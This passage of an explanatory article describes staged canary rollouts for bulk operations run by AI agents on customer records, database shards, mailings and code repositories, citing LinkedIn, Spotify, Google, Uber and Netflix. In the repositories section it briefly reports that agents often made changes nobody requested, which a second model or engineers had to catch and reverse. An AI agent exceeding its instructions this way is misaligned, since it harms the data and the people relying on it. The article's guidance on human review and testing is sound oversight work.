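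The two middle steps therefore added little, which is some evidence for using fewer steps that differ more from each other. But all 484 experiments had reached half the users in practice, so experiments with the worst early problems were probably missing from the data. The algorithm also halted experiments for any large change, including improvements. Because the steps differed only in size, the simulation doesn't show which users should go first.

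### An order for the 50,000 records

Suppose that 60 of the company's employees are also its customers, so their records are on the list. The company could then use four slices:

| Slice | What it can show | What remains unknown | What stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test tenant:** 200 invented records, with sessions as long and as many agents at once as in the full run | Whether the tools work, whether the agent obeys a mock legal hold, and whether agents disrupt one another | How the agent handles the oddities of real data | A change to a mock held record, or to anything outside the instruction |
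| **Internal records:** the 60 employees' records, taken from the final list | Whether the list is right, whether billing and delivery accept the changes, and whether staff can undo them | How often the agent fails on other customers' records | A record that shouldn't be on the list, a failed undo, or an error in a connected system |
| **Production slice:** 150 ordinary records, 20 with foreign addresses, 15 shared and 15 under legal hold | How the agent handles each known kind of record | The overall failure rate to within a fraction of a per cent, and rare faults that nobody has listed | A proposed change to a held record, a wrong match between two customers, or two mistakes with the same cause |
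| **Larger random slice:** 1,000 of the remaining records | The overall failure rate, and most faults that affect at least 0.3% of records | Rarer faults, and those that develop late in the run | More than four mistakes |

The production slice is the first to put customers outside the company at risk. To limit that risk, the agent only proposes changes to the 15 held records, and it links suspected duplicates instead of merging them. The company can test merging in the test tenant first, and then on the records of employees who agree to it.

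Two mistakes with the same cause are a reason to stop, because there are probably more. If two of the 150 ordinary records show the same fault, the best estimate is that about 600 of the 46,000 have it. A single misplaced postcode is weaker evidence of a pattern, but someone should still find out what caused it.

The random slice comes last because it needs to be large, which means a common fault would damage many records. A fault that affects 150 ordinary records has a 61% chance of going undetected in the production slice but only about a 5% chance in 1,000 random records. But if the agent started with those 1,000 and the instruction made it put the postcode in the wrong field of three records in ten, about 300 customers would have wrong addresses before anyone checked. Running the operation on the test tenant first would reveal that fault without affecting any customers.

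The limit of four mistakes is right for a company that will accept a failure rate of up to 1%. If the agent makes four or fewer mistakes in 1,000 records, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The test is strict, because an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would fail it 56% of the time. With 2,000 records and a limit of 12 mistakes, the company could have the same confidence and that agent would pass 79% of the time, but people would have twice as many records to check.

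Checks should be stricter when mistakes can't be undone. In the early steps of an experiment, LinkedIn accepts up to a 20% chance of letting a harmful experiment go further, but only a 1% chance of wrongly halting a safe one. Xu and colleagues justify this by the company's ability to find bad experiments quickly. The same preference for continuing would suit address corrections if the old addresses have been saved. For irreversible merges, it should be reversed, accepting more wrongful halts so that fewer harmful merges go through.

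About 48,700 records remain after the random slice. The company should still check a few from each later batch to catch faults that develop late.

### Why a changed prompt needs a fresh slice

If a slice fails and the team fixes the prompt, running the agent on the same records again shows whether the fix works on those records. A clean result is much weaker evidence that the fix works on the other records, because the team wrote the new prompt after seeing the ones in the slice.

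Suppose the agent gets 5% of the 50,000 records wrong, and the 2,500 bad records fall into 250 groups of ten, each with its own cause. A random slice of 200 contains about ten failures, probably from ten different groups. The team adds a rule for each group's cause. The agent now gets all 200 records right, but the new rules have fixed only 100 of the 2,500 bad records, including those in the slice. It would still get 4.8% of the remaining records wrong.

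If a single fault had caused all 2,500 failures, one new rule could have brought the failure rate in the remainder to zero. A second run on the old slice would look equally clean whether that rate was zero or 4.8%. A fresh random slice of 200 would almost certainly distinguish the two cases, since at 4.8% it would contain no failures only about once in 20,000 draws.

After refining a prompt with a few files, as Anthropic advises, it would be sensible to run the final prompt on some files that weren't used to write it. Anthropic's advice leaves out this step.

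At Spotify, prompts that worked in one repository have failed in others. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025), a series about agents that change code across the company, describes prompts that try to cover every case but fail when the agent meets something unexpected. An agent given a reused prompt may also be unable to do the task, for example because the repository's version of a programming language lacks a required feature. Spotify advises stating when the agent should do nothing. It also says that its prompts evolve by trial and error and that it had no structured way to compare them.

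A change of model calls for a fresh slice even if the prompt stays the same. The first agent Spotify built did best with strict step-by-step instructions, whereas Claude Code did better when the prompt described the desired result and left the method open. A prompt tuned for one could therefore work poorly with the other. The company should also fix the exact model version for the whole operation, so that an update halfway through doesn't make the earlier results out of date.

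New tools can change an agent's behaviour too. If the company gives its agent an address-lookup service after the production slice, the agent may start to "correct" addresses that it would previously have left alone. Spotify limits its agent's tools because each one adds unpredictability.

After any such change, the team can quickly repeat the run on the test tenant and then draw new records for the production slice. The old slice is still useful for checking that a new prompt hasn't broken something that used to work, but the agent should process copies of those records as they were before the first run. The team needs another fresh slice each time it rewrites the prompt in response to the last slice's results. A frame of 50,000 records can supply ten slices of 200, but a frame of 100 repositories can't supply many slices of a useful size.

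### A plan for shards

A shard is one part of a split database, usually with its own share of the customers. Suppose an agent has to delete an unused column from each of 40 shards. It should sample whole shards, because the deletion changes a shard's structure. A single shard may hold 2.5% of all customers, so the agent should delete the column from a restored backup first.

A shard is low-stakes if it gets few requests and staff have recently practised restoring it. Typical edge cases are the busiest shard, one that belongs almost entirely to a single large customer, one with an older version of the database software, and one that the company is currently moving data out of. With only 40 shards, the agent can pick these directly instead of relying on a random sample to include them. After the backup and a low-stakes shard, it can run the operation on one edge case of each kind, pausing after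 each, before it starts on groups of ordinary shards.

Shards tend to run the same software, so a mistake in the agent's procedure will probably show up in almost any of them. Damage to one shard can also affect others, because they may share a network or hold copies of one another's data. Within each region, AWS changes only one cell (its name for an internal shard) at a time. Microsoft updates an Azure region before the region paired with it for backup. A company should likewise change a shard and its copy one after the other, since an agent that damaged both at once could leave nothing to restore from.

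The run should stop if any rows are missing afterwards, a program turns out to need the deleted column, or the shard responds more slowly than before.

### A plan for recipients

For a mailing, the slice should be a sample of people rather than email addresses, because someone with three addresses could otherwise get three copies. Employees are low-stakes recipients only if the message contains no real customer's data, because a wrongly addressed invoice reveals private information no matter who receives it.

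Sending a test email to a colleague is enough to catch a broken link or a missing picture, but it reveals little about an agent that writes a different message for each customer. Such an agent should first write messages for 200 real customers, with a minimum number from each stratum. The mail system should hold these messages in the outbox while people allowed to see the customer data read them. Useful strata include customers with no first name on file, those who need another language, those who have unsubscribed, and addresses that forward to a whole department.

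The company can then send a small random slice of the messages. Complaints are a slow and unreliable signal at this size. If one recipient in 200 would complain, a slice of 200 has a 37% chance of producing no complaints. The people who respond first may also be unusual. Xu and colleagues warn that a one-day experiment is biased towards heavy users, and LinkedIn measures a new feature's effect for at least a week. A reminder about tomorrow's appointment can't wait that long, so the company has to find most problems by checking the messages beforehand.

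Errors in one message are usually unrelated to errors in the next, unless the agent writes many messages in one session and carries a detail from one customer over to another. Delivery is less independent, because if the first recipients mark the message as spam, their email provider may block it for everyone else. The company should stop at the first message that contains someone else's data or is addressed to a person who has unsubscribed.

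### A plan for repositories

The best-documented practice is for code repositories. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* describes how Google divides a change to its enormous shared codebase into pieces along project and ownership boundaries. Engineers can test, review and commit each piece separately, and files that must change together stay in the same piece. This is also a good way to choose the units that make up a canary slice. In a company with many small repositories, the right unit is usually one repository, unless two repositories must change together to work.

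A pull request works like a dry run until someone merges it, so the first slices can be large. Spotify lets engineers preview a change in every target repository and then run each repository's tests on a temporary copy of the code before anyone receives a pull request. Its older system made changes with scripts. According to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), an agent replaced only the script, and the company still chooses repositories, reviews changes and merges them as before. The older practice should therefore carry over fairly well, though an agent is less predictable than a script.

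Merging the changes raises the risk. For changes made by its agent, Spotify recommends starting with lower-risk services and checking that the pull requests merge cleanly and the software still builds before moving to the next tier. Uber's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* describes a stricter process for shared code. Uber ranks its services from tier 5, the least critical, to tier 0. A set share of one tier has to deploy successfully before the next tier can start, and too many failures stop the change and alert its author.

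A low-stakes repository should also have good tests and alarms, because otherwise a clean result means little. Uber is considering giving less weight to services that often miss problems. Spotify introduced gradual rollouts partly because a bad change to a data pipeline (a program that processes data on a schedule) may corrupt the data without causing an error. Many pipelines run only once a day, so Spotify has to wait for at least one run before judging the slice.

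Typical edge cases are repositories with few tests, unusual build tools or an old language version. Google's engineers use the name "haunted graveyards" for systems so old or complicated that nobody dares to change them. Many repositories also copy the same template or rely on the same library, so the team may learn little more from ten that share a template than from one.

A migration at Spotify shows why framework can be a good stratum. A later part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* series describes replacing two datasets that about 1,800 pipelines, built on three frameworks, used directly. On two of the frameworks, the agent often matched old fields to the wrong new ones until the team put a table of every match in the prompt. On the third, Scio, the code varied so much between teams that Spotify gave up on using the agent for the time being. The company rolled out 240 automated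 pull requests in all. Most of the repositories involved had few automated tests, so their owners had to test the changes by hand.

The result to watch for is a change that passes every test and is still wrong. An earlier part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) ranks this as the most serious failure, well above producing no pull request or one that fails its tests. Spotify has a second language model compare each change with the prompt. That model rejects about a quarter of the agent's sessions, most often because the agent did something nobody requested. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that kept only code that passed its unit tests, but in most cases an engineer still had to reverse some of the model's changes because they were wrong or unnecessary.

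Netflix started with a harmless change rather than harmless items. Bleifer's *Confidently Automating Changes Across a Diverse Fleet* describes adding a trivial logging change to 120 of the company's roughly 4,100 services. Since the change could hardly break anything, any trouble had to come from the automation or the service. The exercise took 86 days, and 44% of the services needed help from a person, often because nobody had noticed a pull request or because a deployment was waiting for manual approval. After Netflix fixed many of these problems, a run on more than 2,000 services took 26 days, and 21% of them needed help.

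The company with 50,000 customer records could apply this idea by having its agent write the date in an unused field of a few hundred real records before correcting any names. This would test permissions, logging and connected systems at almost no risk, but it would not test the agent's judgement.

### When one slice is enough

Much of the time spent on a long sequence may be wasted. Before LinkedIn changed its method, an average experiment went through four steps of about six days each. People waited about as long at 5% of users as at 50%, even though the small step was meant only to catch serious harm. Xu and colleagues concluded that most experiments need just two phases, one to limit risk and one to measure the effect. At Uber, a simulation predicted that the original settings would delay some critical services by at least 40 hours, so the company adjusted them to meet a target of 24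 hours.

Waiting can also do harm. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a feature that lowers revenue by 1% loses more money when shown to 10% of users for two weeks than when shown to 50% for two days, and only the larger test is likely to detect the loss. In a bulk operation, wrong addresses from the first slice keep misdirecting parcels while the company prepares the next slice, so staff should correct each one as soon as they find it. Other customers also move house during the wait, so a frame that was accurate in March may be out of date by May.

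People may also check less carefully as they grow to trust the process. Wright reports that project owners at Google often gave large automated changes only a cursory review because they trusted the engineers behind them. Someone who has approved three clean slices might give the fourth only a quick look, though it is the largest slice in the order for the 50,000 records.

A rough calculation can show whether another slice is worthwhile. At one minute per record and $50 an hour, having a person check the 1,000 random records costs about $830. Suppose the earlier slices could have missed a fault that would spoil 0.5% of the remaining records, or about 240. If each mistake costs $400, the fault would cost nearly $100,000, so the slice is worthwhile even if there is only a 1% chance that the fault exists. If staff can repair each mistake for $5, the fault would cost only about $1,200, and the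 chance would have to be around 70% to justify the slice.

One slice is often enough when mistakes are easy to find and reverse. If a script reformats addresses and the company has saved the old ones, a single production slice with a minimum number of records from each stratum will usually do. One slice may also be enough when the company repeats a recent operation unchanged on similar records. If there are only 60 records, people can check every proposed change in a dry run and skip the slice. The full sequence is justified when an operation merges customer records that nobody can separate again.
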